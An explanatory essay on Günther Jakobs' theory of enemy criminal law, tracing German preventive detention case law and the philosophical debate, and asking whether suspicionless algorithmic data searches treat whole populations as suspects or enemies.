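# Jakobs' enemy criminal law and mass data surveillance: when everyone is treated as a suspect

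## Background: suspicion, dangerousness and the vocabulary of enemy criminal law

The German jurist Günther Jakobs coined the term enemy criminal law (*Feindstrafrecht*) for criminal law that aims to remove a danger rather than respond to a wrong. Under its counterpart, citizen criminal law (*Bürgerstrafrecht*), the state waits until someone has outwardly acted and then punishes the deed to confirm that the broken norm still holds. English-language criminologists also call enemy criminal law "enemy penology". Jakobs had terrorists and persistent serious offenders in mind, but later writers argue that racial profiling and automated searches of large databases spread the treatment of enemies to whole populations (the extension claim).

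A citizen in Jakobs' sense is anyone, whatever their nationality, whom the law treats as a person bound and protected by its norms. A Brazilian tourist who steals a coat in Munich is therefore a citizen, while a terrorist with a German passport may be an enemy. Enemy criminal law is a concept rather than a statute, so no court convicts anyone under it. In his 2004 article *Bürgerstrafrecht und Feindstrafrecht*, Jakobs presents citizen criminal law and enemy criminal law as "ideal types", two poles that hardly ever occur in pure form, with most real rules somewhere between them.

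### How an ordinary criminal case begins

A criminal case normally starts from an event, such as a reported burglary, and the police then look for whoever did it. Section 152 of Germany's Criminal Procedure Code requires prosecutors to take action on any prosecutable offence "provided there are sufficient factual indications", a threshold German lawyers call initial suspicion. A hunch does not meet it, nor does the fact that any city of a million people has some burglars. Harsher steps need stronger grounds. A court opens a trial only if it thinks a conviction is likely on the existing evidence, and a judge can order someone held before trial only after finding a strong suspicion against that person.

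Once an investigation focuses on someone, suspicion links that person to a particular offence, and they can answer it. Under section 136 of the code, the examiner must begin by telling the accused what offence they face. The examiner must also inform them of their rights to stay silent, consult a lawyer and ask for evidence to be taken in their defence. The examination must give them "the opportunity to dispel the grounds for suspecting him or her". If the case goes to trial, section 155 confines the court to the offence and the people named in the charges.

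Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the presumption of innocence protects everyone "charged with a criminal offence" until the state has proved guilt according to law. It puts the burden of proof on the prosecution and bars officials from treating an accused person as guilty before the verdict, but it does not bar them from suspecting anyone. Lawyers see no contradiction in presuming a man innocent while he is held in pre-trial custody on strong suspicion.

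Critics of mass surveillance often say that it abolishes the presumption of innocence. They usually mean that it breaks a rule that applies earlier in the process, which is that officials need some ground for suspecting a person before investigating them. A search of people's data without any such ground, called a suspicionless search, can break this rule without changing the burden of proof at trial. Taken literally, the critics' claim is hard to sustain, since most people whose data the state searches are never charged.

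### Danger in police law

German police follow the law of criminal procedure when they investigate an offence. When they try to prevent harm, they follow police law, most of which the individual states enact. *Untenable Situation of German Criminal Law*, an article about overburdened criminal courts, places police law within administrative law and likewise distinguishes interference with people's rights that aims to avert dangers from interference that aims to prosecute offences.

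The central concept of police law is danger. German lawyers generally call a situation a concrete danger if, left to run its course, it is sufficiently likely to soon harm something the law protects, such as life, health or property. A danger can exist without a crime or a culprit. If builders in Cologne dig up an unexploded wartime bomb, the police can clear the street and carry out a resident who refuses to leave, even though she has done nothing wrong. Often the danger comes from a person. For example, the police can order a man who has threatened to beat his partner to stay away from their home for some days. To do so, they need facts that support a forecast of harm, but not proof of an offence.

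The presumption of innocence barely protects that man, because nobody has charged him with anything. He has to rely on the requirements that the danger be concrete and the measure proportionate to it. Authorities often justify searches of whole databases as averting danger, and much of the legal dispute is then about how concrete the danger must be before the search may start.

### Punishment and preventive detention

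German criminal courts also consider both past guilt and future danger. They impose penalties (fines and imprisonment) for guilt, and what the Criminal Code calls measures of reform and prevention for dangerousness. A mild and very common measure is taking away the licence of a driver who has shown himself unfit to drive. The harshest is preventive detention (*Sicherungsverwahrung*), which keeps a person confined after he has served his whole sentence.

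Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished imprisonment as punishment from preventive detention in its *judgment of the Second Senate of 4 May 2011*. The state may imprison someone as punishment only for a wrong that person culpably committed, and the degree of blame limits the length of the sentence. The sole purpose of preventive detention, which is not based on culpability, is to protect society in future from people a court judges highly dangerous because of their previous conduct. It is legitimate only as long as the public's interest in safety outweighs the detainee's right to liberty, so no one knows at the start how long it will last.

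Few offenders qualify for preventive detention. Under the main rule, according to a German *FAQ* on the subject, the court must be passing a sentence of at least two years for one of the listed offences. The offender must already have received two sentences of at least a year each for such offences and spent at least two years confined for them. He must also have a propensity to commit serious crimes, which the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) described in 2002 as an ingrained inner state that leads the offender to commit new offences again and again. The decision rests on a forecast, and such forecasts are unreliable. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* warns that working out who poses a risk "tests the limits of our predictive capacity", despite the confidence officials now place in risk-profiling tools.

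The National Socialist government introduced preventive detention in November 1933, in a law against "dangerous habitual criminals", and the Federal Republic kept it. For a long time, a first period of detention could last no more than ten years. Merkel (2010), in *Incompatible Contrasts*, counts the removal of this limit in 1998 among several changes aimed at locking away people presumed dangerous. Some of the people then in detention had committed their offences when ten years was still the maximum, and one of them took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2009 the court held that preventive detention was a penalty, whatever German law called it, and that Germany had therefore increased his punishment retroactively. Detainees lived in regular prisons, and the judges could find no special programme for making them less dangerous.

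The Federal Constitutional Court kept the distinction between punishing and preventing, but in 2011 it ruled that daily life in preventive detention must reflect it. Detention must differ markedly from imprisonment, be used only as a last resort, include intensive therapy and be reviewed by a court at least once a year. Practice fell far short of these requirements. In studies the judges cited, about 30 per cent of detainees received therapy, while some 79 per cent appeared to need it. The court declared the existing rules unconstitutional and gave the legislature until the end of May 2013 to replace them.

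The Strasbourg judges looked past the official label to what the state was actually doing to the detainee, and anyone told that a data search is "only preventive" can do the same. The scale of preventive detention also matters for the comparison with surveillance. In March 2010 courts had ordered it for 536 people, in a country of about 82 million, and each order was based on at least one conviction and an assessment of that individual. The extension claim applies an idea whose standard example covers a few hundred convicted offenders to people who have done nothing, so its defenders need to show a real likeness between being searched and being treated as those offenders were.

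### Jakobs and the course of the debate

Jakobs is an emeritus professor at the Universität Bonn and one of the most discussed German criminal lawyers of his generation. *Strafrecht und Gesellschaft*, a critical commentary on his work edited by Kindhäuser, Kreß and colleagues (2019), runs to 836 pages. He first contrasted citizen and enemy criminal law in 1985, in a lecture to German criminal law teachers in Frankfurt. Asholt (2011), in *Die Debatte über das „Feindstrafrecht“ in Deutschland*, reports that the lecture drew little criticism. Most listeners took it for an accurate and rather disapproving description of laws that punish people for mere preparation. The outcry came after a conference in Berlin in October 1999, where Jakobs said that he could see no alternative to an enemy criminal law. In 2004 he restated the theory in an article written with the attacks of 11 September 2001 in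 mind.

The sociologist Susanne Krasmann brought the dispute to English-speaking criminologists in *The enemy on the border* (2007), which criticised enemy penology as a programme for a preventive state. *Ethical Questions in NLP Research* (Sudhakar and Singh, 2018), a short computer science paper on the misuse of automated language analysis, made the link to data. It cited Krasmann's account and warned about states combining enemy penology with big data and large-scale surveillance.

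The related term "pre-crime" appears in much of the same literature. *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism* (McCulloch and Pickering, 2009) takes it from the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who described a society in which forestalling risks "competes with and even takes precedence over responding to wrongs done". Pre-crime concerns the timing of state intervention, which comes before the offence. Enemy criminal law adds a claim about status, that the person targeted no longer counts fully as a person in law. A state can act early against people while respecting their legal standing, as when police order a threatening man to leave his home but he remains free to challenge the order in court. Evidence that states now intervene earlier therefore does not by itself show that they treat anyone as an enemy.

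### What algorithmic surveillance consists of

Algorithmic surveillance, as discussed here, has three steps. An organisation collects records about a large number of people. Software matches the records against a list of names or a pattern of behaviour. It then scores the results, and any score above a chosen threshold produces a flag, an automated result that singles a person out for further attention.

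Banks check their customers' payments every day. Suppose a woman sends 900 euros to a cousin abroad. Her bank stores the names, amount, time and destination, as it does for every payment by every customer. One program compares the cousin's name with international sanctions lists. Another compares the payment with the woman's usual habits and with known patterns of money laundering, and gives it a score. Nearly always, nothing happens and she never learns of the checks. But if the cousin shares a name with someone on a list, or the score is high, an employee looks at the payment and may delay it. The employee may also report it to the authorities, in which case money-laundering law forbids the bank to tell her.

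Matching against a list and matching against a pattern raise different problems. Somebody put each name on the sanctions list for reasons, good or bad, that concerned the person listed. The woman's cousin was mistaken for someone on that list, and a date of birth may clear that up. But nobody had any reason to think about the woman herself before the program matched her to a pattern. The search itself produced the suspicion, if that is the right word. In an ordinary investigation, investigators have grounds for suspicion before they search someone's records, and the accused eventually learns what those grounds are. A person with a high score may never get the chance to dispel the suspicion.

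### Watched, suspected, treated as an enemy

Writers on surveillance easily conflate the claims that everyone is watched, that everyone is suspected, and that everyone is treated as an enemy. These claims differ in strength, and each needs its own evidence.

"Everyone is watched" is a statement about data collection. Checking it means finding out whose records an organisation holds, how long it keeps them, and who can search them. For bank payments, the statement is almost literally true of anyone with an account.

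"Everyone is suspected" cannot be true in the sense of the Criminal Procedure Code, because a suspicionless search by definition starts without grounds against anybody. People who say this must mean something looser, perhaps that the state treats each person as a possible offender until a computer has cleared them. Whether that counts as suspicion is debatable. Police at roadside alcohol checks also make drivers who have given no sign of drinking show that they are sober, and few of those drivers feel accused.

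To say that everyone is treated as an enemy is to claim far more than that everyone is treated as a suspect. In Jakobs' terms, the state would have to stop treating people as bearers of rights and treat them only as sources of danger to be controlled by force. The evidence would have to come from what officials do to people after the search, including whether they detain them or exclude them from ordinary life, and whether those people can find out why and object. Delaying a customer's payment by a day falls far short of this, but secretly barring a traveller from flying, with no hearing to contest the ban, comes much closer.

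## Jakobs' case for a separate criminal law for enemies

Jakobs bases his argument about what the state may do to enemies, such as terrorists, on a theory of ordinary punishment. That theory explains why he thinks a criminal, such as a thief, normally remains a citizen, and what would have to happen for the state to stop treating him as one.

### Punishment as a reply to the offender

Jakobs, in *Bürgerstrafrecht und Feindstrafrecht*, treats a crime as a claim about a norm. Someone who steals a bicycle asserts by his conduct that the rule against theft does not bind him. Other people take the claim seriously because he is a rational person whose actions mean something. By punishing him, the state replies that his view does not count and that the rule still holds. A three-year-old who wheels the same bicycle away needs no such reply, because people do not read a small child's conduct as a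 claim about the rule. In Jakobs' view, the state takes an offender seriously as a person by punishing him.

Jakobs thinks criminal law should protect the validity of norms, whereas German criminal lawyers often say that it exists to protect "legal goods" such as life, health and property. In *Feindstrafrecht*, a philosophical dissertation on the theory, Kratz (2021) quotes Jakobs' remark that no punishment has ever repaired a damaged good. A life sentence does nothing for the murder victim, but it can uphold the general expectation that people do not kill.

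Prison also physically stops a burglar from breaking into houses, and Jakobs doubts that imprisonment would have become the usual response to serious crime without this advantage. To that extent the state is restraining a dangerous individual rather than communicating with him, so even a routine prison sentence contains a little enemy criminal law. Preventive detention is mainly restraint, and Jakobs describes it as fighting danger instead of communicating. He still counts it as criminal law, in a wide sense, because a court can order it only after an offence.

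### The nephew, the park and cognitive assurance

Jakobs' example of a normal crime is a nephew who kills his rich uncle to inherit sooner. No state collapses over such a case. The nephew does not oppose the law as such, and he relies on the state to protect his own life and his new property. He wants a world in which the law secures life and property while he may take both from his uncle. This is plainly contradictory, and Jakobs thinks such a world is not even conceivable. He calls a crime of this kind a "repairable slip". The state has no reason to destroy the nephew. It takes away some of his means of living as he likes, and so makes him, as a citizen, compensate for the damage he has done to the norm.

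This works only if people can still expect the nephew to live within the law by and large, despite what he did. Jakobs explains this condition by arguing that any norm, even one that is correct or enacted by a parliament, is real only if it shapes how people behave. Someone who has good reason to fear robbery or death in a certain park will stay out of it unless she has to go in, and knowing that robbery is illegal will not help her. If enough places become like that park, the norm turns into an "empty promise".

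Jakobs argues that people can plan by what others ought to do only if it does not diverge too far from what others will actually do. He accepts that, in theory, wrongful conduct remains wrong however often it occurs, but he points out that people have bodies as well as rights and want to get through life unharmed. He calls the factual grounds for expecting lawful behaviour cognitive assurance.

Jakobs then applies the same reasoning to people, and the rest of his theory depends on this step. In his terms, we regard someone as an individual when we see a being that calculates pleasure and pain and try to predict and steer its behaviour, and as a person when we assume that he is guided by right and wrong. Jakobs maintains that nobody can keep up this assumption indefinitely against all the evidence. Like a norm, legal personhood needs some basis in fact, and it needs more when more important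 norms are at stake.

Jakobs thinks the state eventually treats some offenders as a shopkeeper treats a persistent thief. The shopkeeper lets strangers walk among the shelves because nearly all of them pay. If one of them steals a bottle of whisky, she may call the police and still serve him again next month. But if he steals every week and tells her he will continue, she stops reasoning with him and locks him out.

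He does not say exactly where that point lies. He requires people to meet the expectation "by and large" but gives no method for measuring whether they do. Kratz reports that in 2006 Jakobs called the assurance a *Bringschuld*, a term from German private law for a debt that the debtor must bring to the creditor rather than wait for the creditor to collect. On this view, people owe their fellow citizens reasons to trust them. Most never notice this obligation because they meet it by living unremarkably.

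### Who withholds the assurance

For Jakobs, an enemy is someone who lastingly fails to provide this assurance. He finds this idea already in German legislation. Parliament passed laws for "combating" economic crime in 1976 and 1986, terrorism in 1986, and drug trafficking and sexual offences in the 1990s. Jakobs thinks these laws target people who have turned away from the law in their attitudes, in the way they earn their living, or by joining an organisation. He adds that they have "presumably" done so for good. The qualification matters because it means the state acts on an inference about someone's future conduct.

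Jakobs finds it obvious that the state should treat an everyday offender as a person who has acted wrongly. This becomes harder with a habitual offender or a member of a criminal gang, because the danger of further crimes becomes more prominent. It is hardest with the terrorist, by whom he means someone who rejects the legitimacy of the legal order in principle and therefore sets out to destroy it. Unlike the nephew, who wanted to profit from that order, the terrorist wants nothing from it.

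Jakobs illustrates the difference by comparing a lone killer with the founder of a terrorist group. Under sections 22 and 212 of the Criminal Code, a man who decides by himself to kill his neighbour becomes punishable only when he directly sets about the killing. Under section 129a, the founder becomes punishable as soon as he sets up the group, perhaps years before any attack and with only a vague idea of what the attack will be. By Jakobs' figures, the founder still faces three to fifteen years in prison, compared with five to fifteen for the would-be killer. Jakobs suggests that the founder's sentence is in substance preventive detention, which the state imposes in advance and calls punishment.

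Jakobs accepts that a state can prosecute a terrorist as an ordinary criminal, since murder remains murder when the killer has radical aims. But he asks whether the state should bind itself to respect as a person someone who gives no grounds for expecting him to behave as one. He argues that it should not, because citizens have a right to security, and a state that went on treating such a man as a person would violate that right. He concludes that the state is obliged, not merely permitted, to stop doing so.

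Jakobs wants a separate law for enemies in order to protect everyone else. He values citizen criminal law because it restrains vengeful feeling, reacts to outward deeds rather than mere preparation, and respects the accused as a person during the proceedings. He argues that if legislators use the same code to fight terrorists, they will weaken these protections for burglars and tax evaders too. He therefore proposes a separate name, "enemy criminal law", for whatever the state must do against terrorists in order to survive. He also describes it as "tamed war".

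### What he takes from the philosophers

Jakobs looks for predecessors among the social contract philosophers. For Jean-Jacques Rousseau, anyone who breaks the law attacks the contract, ceases to be a member of the state and makes war on it. When the state executes him, he dies "less as a citizen than as an enemy". Ambos (2006), in *Feindstrafrecht*, adds that Rousseau thought such an offender was no longer a "moral person", so the victor could kill him under the right of war, although Rousseau criticized any such right elsewhere.

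Johann Gottlieb Fichte argued that a citizen who broke the social contract on a single point, even through carelessness, strictly speaking lost all his rights as a citizen and as a human being. He softened this with a second contract that let most offenders atone for their guilt. Jakobs asks in a footnote how anybody could make a contract with an outlaw. Fichte excluded premeditated murderers from this second contract. The state declares the murderer "a piece of cattle" and executes him as a security measure, not as a punishment. Ambos reports that Fichte could find no legal reason for or against the first passer-by torturing and killing such a man.

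Jakobs rejects this view that every offender is an enemy. He argues that a legal order must in principle keep criminals within the law, for two reasons. First, an offender has a right to put things right with society, which requires him to keep his legal standing. Second, he has a duty to make amends, and only persons can have duties, so a thief who became an outlaw by stealing would have released himself from what he owes his victim.

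Jakobs finds a better model in Thomas Hobbes, who let ordinary criminals remain citizens but made an exception for rebels. In Hobbes' view, rebels renounce their subjection to the state and so relapse into a condition of war, and the state punishes them as enemies rather than as subjects. Kratz, citing the legal philosopher Reinhard Merkel, notes that Hobbes' Latin distinguishes a private enemy, such as a hated neighbour (*inimicus*), from a public enemy, such as a rebel or traitor (*hostis*). German and English use one word for both.

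Jakobs claims that nobody can leave society at will, and in a footnote he corrects Hobbes, whose rebel might seem to do so. A rebel cannot withdraw from an institution by giving notice, Jakobs argues, so what matters is that he has in fact ended his subjection. Werkmeister, in *International Criminal Law as a Means to Fight the “Hostes Humani Generis”?*, accordingly describes the enemy's exclusion in this theory as self-exclusion. On this account the state responds to what the enemy has made of himself, but in practice a legislature or court must still decide that he has made himself an enemy.

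Jakobs draws on a long footnote in Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace*. Kant argues there that someone living in a state of nature, under no common law with his neighbours, constantly threatens them even if he has done nothing to them yet. They may force him either to join them under a common law or to leave the neighbourhood. Jakobs applies this to people inside a modern state who will not be forced to live lawfully. Society may expel them or, he adds, place them in preventive detention.

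The passage does not readily fit Jakobs' purpose. Kant was writing about people and nations that share no legal order, whereas a terrorist in Hamburg lives under German law. In the same footnote, Kant says that people who share a legal order may treat someone as hostile only after he has actively done harm. Jakobs responds by reading "hostile" there as ordinary punishment under the criminal law. He also concedes that his interpretation clashes with Kant's strict ban on lying, which applies whether or not the other party behaves decently. Kratz notes that Jakobs tends to take single arguments or quotations from the classics and rarely discusses a theory as a whole. The argument from cognitive assurance does not depend on Kant, but Kant supports it less than Jakobs suggests.

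Jakobs extends the same reasoning to international criminal courts. He argues that where nobody has yet established human rights in practice, the trial of a dictator who violates them helps to create a functioning order, whereas the nephew broke one that already existed. He compares Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, with "citizen Capet", as French revolutionaries called the deposed Louis XVI. He says neither man was part of the society that put him on trial. Jakobs supports universal human rights and accepts that states may punish those who violate them, but he objects to presenting the defendants as citizens who broke the law when, in his view, the court is using force against dangerous enemies.

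### What the enemy keeps

Jakobs holds that nearly all offenders, even a nephew who murders his uncle, remain citizens throughout their trial and sentence. He does not claim, as readers often think, that lawbreakers in general forfeit their rights. He discusses Rousseau and Fichte, who treat every criminal as an enemy, in order to disagree with them.

Jakobs says that the state need not exclude an enemy from all rights, and gives the example of a man in preventive detention who still owns his property. The state may also refrain from measures available to it, especially where they would make a later peace impossible. Enemy criminal law follows rules, which for Jakobs is enough to distinguish it from an outburst of anger. According to Werkmeister, Jakobs considers in other writings whether it might be wrong to use an enemy merely to deter others.

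Because citizen and enemy criminal law are ideal types, the state can treat the same person in both ways at once. A terrorist who stands trial with the rights of an ordinary defendant is still formally a person, and even a routine case involves some slight defence against future danger. It therefore makes more sense to ask how far a particular rule treats those it affects as sources of danger than to ask whether a given country "has" enemy criminal law.

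These limits are weaker than they may appear. Jakobs writes that the state *need not* take all the enemy's rights, which does not forbid it from doing so. He describes citizen criminal law as everybody's law, including the offender's, and enemy criminal law as the law of those who stand against the enemy, which towards the enemy himself is only physical force. The detainee keeps his property, but the theory gives him no claim of his own that would stop the state from going further. Werkmeister also concludes that only prudence restrains the state.

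### From the oversalted soup to "no visible alternative"

When Jakobs introduced the distinction in 1985, he used it to defend privacy. He argued that the state should punish people only for conduct that leaves their private sphere. Asholt recounts Jakobs' example of a cook who wants to poison a guest but confuses the arsenic with the salt and serves an oversalted soup. Nobody would see this as a matter for the criminal law without knowing what the cook was thinking, and Jakobs held that the state should not inquire into that unless some outward act gives it a reason. He observed that the soup is annoying but doesn't make anyone doubt that the norms protecting life still hold.

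Jakobs made a similar argument about conspiracy. The law does not punish a person for planning a crime alone in private. Jakobs argued that two people who privately agree to commit one disturb society no more than the lone planner does, so they should not be punishable either. He classed rules that reach into this private sphere as enemy criminal law and called them a "declaration of bankruptcy" by a free order. Kratz quotes him as saying that enemy criminal law optimizes the protection of legal goods, while citizen criminal law optimizes people's spheres of freedom.

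By 1999 the tone had changed. According to Asholt, Jakobs now identified enemy criminal law by four marks:

- The law moves punishment forward in time, to acts that merely prepare a crime. Section 129a is the standard example.
- Legislators do not reduce the sentence to match, although the offender has done far less than someone who carries out an attack.
- They present their laws as a way of combating a group of offenders, often in the title.
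- They cut back the rights of the accused in criminal proceedings.

Jakobs said that a state that legislates like this is threatening its enemies, not speaking with its citizens. He expected the number of enemies to grow, and he thought a society conscious of its risks could neither ignore the problem nor solve it with police methods alone. He therefore said he could see no alternative to enemy criminal law. He also wanted legislators to keep it separate from the rest of criminal law, because citizens' freedom would otherwise suffer.

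The marks describe some real laws well. Asholt applies Jakobs' ideas to section 89a, which Germany added to its Criminal Code in 2009. It punishes certain acts in preparation for serious violence against the state, including collecting a substantial sum of money, with six months to ten years in prison. Handing over money is an everyday act that becomes criminal here because of what the people involved intend to do with it. By the standard of the oversalted soup, the state is punishing something private. The language of combat is also older than Jakobs' theory. When the West German government proposed a law against subversion in 1951, it said that the state must strike the "enemies of democracy" with relentless severity.

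Still, the marks can indicate enemy criminal law but do not define it. A legislature might lengthen sentences for burglary out of anger, without intending to treat burglars as non-persons. For Kratz, the decisive feature is fighting someone by legal means instead of punishing him, which is closer to Jakobs' account of the purpose of enemy criminal law.

Asholt thinks Jakobs' theory stayed the same between the lectures and only the assumptions about the world changed. In 1985 Jakobs already believed that norms need factual backing. He said then that people cannot plan a life on the knowledge that they would be in the right if someone murdered them. He also already allowed exceptions to the protection of privacy, such as a ban on inciting racial hatred, and would tolerate a temporary suspension of freedom when the legitimacy of the state was in crisis. Asholt infers that the private sphere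 never had a fixed boundary and covers private conduct only as long as it does not disturb the public's trust in its norms. The argument about conspiracy can therefore be reversed. If the public comes to fear two people plotting in a kitchen, it has the same reason to fear one person plotting alone.

### Description or recommendation

Jakobs has repeatedly insisted that he only describes where criminal law is going. Kratz collects evidence for and against this claim. In 2006 Jakobs called his writings on enemy criminal law stocktaking and, at a meeting of defence lawyers in Frankfurt, firmly rejected any approving use of the term. He also rejects torture. But he has written that a society unable to neutralise its enemies will perish. Kratz concludes that Jakobs disowns enemy criminal law in individual statements while justifying it in his arguments, and that he has never worked out in detail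 what such a law would look like or what might replace it.

Ambos finds the concept of enemy criminal law unobjectionable as a tool for analysing and criticising the expansion of criminal law. But he faults Jakobs for having turned it into a political programme, which he thinks states with a fragile rule of law could easily abuse.

The 2004 article supports Kratz and Ambos on this point. It concludes that both kinds of criminal law can be legitimate, and its main argument is that the state *must not* go on treating someone as a person if he provides too little assurance. That claim goes beyond reporting on German legislation. But Jakobs endorses enemy criminal law only for a small group, set apart from the law for everybody else. Most German critics accept his description of section 129a but reject the endorsement.

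### Secret surveillance of an accused person

Jakobs finds the same two poles in criminal procedure. In some respects the accused takes part as a person. He can answer the suspicion against him, and investigators may not obtain his statement by deception, force or improper inducements. In other respects the state compels him without trying to convince him of anything, as when a judge holds him in custody before trial. Jakobs says that the person in law does not run away or destroy evidence, so the judge is locking up the individual, whose fears and drives endanger the proceedings and who to that extent behaves as an enemy.

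Jakobs then adds secret surveillance to the list. Telephone tapping, undercover officers and other covert investigations work only as long as the accused does not know about them. The state therefore cannot involve him as a participant, so it treats him as an object of investigation. These measures have a legal basis, and Jakobs does not call them unlawful. But he says the state excludes the accused from his rights to the extent of the measure and "suspends rights in a legally ordered way".

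This passage gives the extension claim some support in Jakobs' own work, because it shows that enemy treatment can consist of collecting information, without detention or physical force. But Jakobs also counts compulsory blood samples as enemy treatment, and police order those from ordinary drunk drivers. If a blood sample is enough, then treating someone as an enemy is routine, often brief, and leaves most of his rights intact. A critic of surveillance who relies on this passage therefore cannot also assume that the people under surveillance have entirely lost their standing as persons.

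Jakobs is also writing here about somebody already accused of an offence, and he does not discuss searches of people whom the authorities do not suspect. His main argument makes such searches harder to justify as enemy criminal law, because the enemy is someone who has lastingly disappointed the expectation of lawful behaviour. That description does not fit a woman with no criminal record who sends money to her cousin.

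### The plot against Bismarck and the spread of enemy rules

Jakobs worries that enemy rules will reach the wrong people. He writes that both ways of dealing with offenders have their proper place, so officials and legislators can misapply either. Not every criminal opposes the legal order in principle, so he regards the mass of enemy provisions that legislators have introduced into general criminal law as an evil from the standpoint of the rule of law.

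Jakobs' example begins in the 1870s, during the *Kulturkampf*, the German state's struggle with the Catholic Church over control of social institutions. A Belgian named Duchesne told the head of the Jesuits in Belgium and the Archbishop of Paris that he would kill the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, for a considerable sum. Neither the Prussian code of 1851 nor the German code of 1871 punished this kind of preparation for a crime, so the legislature made it an offence in 1876. Preparing one of the gravest crimes carried three months to five years in prison, and preparing any other serious crime carried up to two years. Jakobs thinks these modest penalties show that legislators were still responding to the offender's disturbance of public security, rather than to how dangerous he might become.

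That changed in 1943, under the National Socialists, when the government tied the penalty to that of the planned crime, and so to the harm that might follow. The Federal Republic kept this change, and the provision is now section 30 of the Criminal Code. It covers people who agree to commit a serious crime or try to persuade somebody else to commit one. Two men who plan an ordinary street robbery fall under it, although, like the nephew, they have not rejected the legal order. Jakobs accepts that the state may judge a terrorist by the size of the danger, but he finds no justification for judging the robbers in the same way.

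Jakobs compares section 30 with the contact ban, one of the harshest measures in German procedure. The ban allows the authorities to cut a prisoner off even from his defence lawyer to avert a danger to someone's life, health or liberty. Jakobs considers section 30 more damaging to the rule of law because, he argues, the state denies the status of a person only to suspected terrorists under the contact ban, but to anyone who plans a serious crime or incites another to commit one under section 30.

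## The case against: why most criminal lawyers reject the idea

German criminal lawyers almost unanimously reject Jakobs' theory when they read it as a recommendation. According to Asholt, they object to its warlike vocabulary, its vague definition of the "enemy", its closeness to thinkers such as Carl Schmitt, and its conflict with the German constitution. In *Feindstrafrecht als regulative Idee*, Schick (2012) answers ten objections on Jakobs' behalf, although he does not claim to have disposed of them all.

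The comparison with Schmitt, a jurist who offered his services to the National Socialists, is the harshest charge against Jakobs but one of the weaker ones. Schmitt held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. His enemy is a stranger who need not have committed any crime, whereas Jakobs' enemy is an offender who has disappointed an expectation. Schick adds that National Socialist lawyers praised the 1933 law on habitual criminals for merging punishment with security, while Jakobs wants to keep the two apart.

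In an opinion on a 1944 Nazi bill against "community aliens", the prominent criminal lawyer Edmund Mezger envisaged one criminal law for the general public and another for particular groups. Ambos thinks the parallel with Jakobs' two kinds of law is obvious, though he considers Jakobs himself above suspicion. The resemblance is a good reason to examine Jakobs' proposal closely, but it does not show what is wrong with it.

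### Does anyone have to earn legal personhood?

Jakobs takes his contrast between the pleasure-seeking individual and the norm-guided person from Kant. Kantians reply that both descriptions fit every human being at once. A man planning a bombing can still tell right from wrong, which is why people blame him. If personhood rests on that capacity, he remains a person however badly he behaves. The legal philosopher Katrin Gierhake, who examined Jakobs' theory from this standpoint, concluded that a liberal state cannot justify a criminal law for enemies at all.

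The German constitution also counts against enemy criminal law, because Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable and protects everyone, including people who have behaved appallingly. Critics further object to the duty Jakobs places on citizens to show that they are trustworthy. Frank Saliger, one of the criminal lawyers Schick quotes, complains that it would no longer be enough for citizens to avoid crime, and that they would have to present themselves as reliably law-abiding or risk elimination as a source of danger.

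Schick replies in Jakobs' defence that every human being is potentially a person, because everyone is capable of fulfilling duties. But for someone to be a person in law, others must also expect him to fulfil those duties and treat him accordingly. If a state takes away someone's basic rights but still calls him a person, he is one in name only.

Schick's example is a provision of the Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision in 2006. But in the same judgment, the court reasoned that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would respect them as persons, because it would hold them to the consequences of their own choices. Schick sides with Jakobs here and regards the loss of the right to life as an extreme form of depersonalisation.

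The court's reasoning seems less strange when compared with an ordinary case of self-defence. A woman who shoots a man attacking her with a knife does not declare him a non-person. She still owes it to him to stop if he drops the knife and backs away.

The Kantian objection therefore succeeds against Jakobs' claim that the state must stop treating some people as persons. He argues that because we cannot rely on a man, we need not treat him as a bearer of rights, but this does not follow. A bank may refuse to lend to a bankrupt because it expects him to default, but it still has to pay out the money in his account. Jakobs' defenders can fairly say that states often proclaim everyone's dignity and then ignore it.

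Jakobs' claims also conflict with each other. He rejected Fichte's idea of the outlaw partly because only persons can have duties. Yet he insists that the enemy keeps all his duties, since otherwise the enemy could not commit a crime. The enemy must then still be a person, and Jakobs' remark that enemies are "at present non-persons" cannot be literally true. Schick replies that the exclusion is always partial and covers only the rights that bear on the danger. This makes the theory consistent but reduces it to the much more modest claim that the state may restrict the rights of dangerous people, which most of Jakobs' critics already accept.

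### Confining dangerous people without treating them as enemies

Preventive detention is a hard case for both Jakobs and his critics. If Germany can confine people for what they may do next and still treat them as persons, Jakobs is wrong to think that fighting a danger means setting personhood aside. Otherwise, his critics must either give up preventive detention or admit that they too treat some people as enemies.

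In 1986, a court in Marburg sentenced the applicant in *M. v. Germany* to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, followed by preventive detention. By September 2001 he had served the old ten-year maximum for such detention, but the authorities continued to hold him. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated his right to liberty and the ban on retroactive penalties.

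The European Convention allows detention after a conviction. But the Marburg judges could have ordered no more than ten years, so their judgment could not justify the years that followed. The Convention also allows a state to detain someone to prevent an offence. The Strasbourg judges confined this to a concrete and specific offence, so a general propensity to crime was not enough, and nobody could say when, where or against whom M. would offend. This is a serious obstacle to detaining people simply as enemies, because in Jakobs' theory an enemy is someone with a lasting disposition, whether or not he is planning a particular crime.

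Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected M.'s complaint in 2004. In its 2011 judgment, it described preventive detention as a kind of special sacrifice that the state imposes on detainees for the safety of others. The judges held that the state owes detainees more than confinement because they have already been punished for their crimes. Besides therapy and yearly reviews, the court required that detainees have an enforceable legal claim to measures meant to make them less dangerous, and help in pursuing it. The authorities must also relax detainees' conditions as far as safety permits.

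The court set a stricter test for people whose detention parliament had extended retroactively. Until new legislation came into force, the authorities could keep holding them only if specific facts showed a high risk that they would commit the most serious violent or sexual crimes and they had a mental disorder. Courts had to release the others by the end of 2011. Germany then reformed the system and set up separate facilities. In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the Grand Chamber of the Strasbourg court accepted that a man's detention was no longer a penalty once he was held in one of these facilities to treat his mental disorder.

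A state can therefore confine someone as dangerous and still treat him as a person. The detainee can demand reasons, challenge the forecast and sue for the therapy that might lead to his release. A patient in quarantine similarly loses her freedom of movement but keeps her right to object. Jakobs would call this a whitewash, because he holds that coercion always depersonalises whoever suffers it. But on that view the police also depersonalise a shoplifter when they arrest her, so depersonalisation does not distinguish enemies from anyone else the state coerces.

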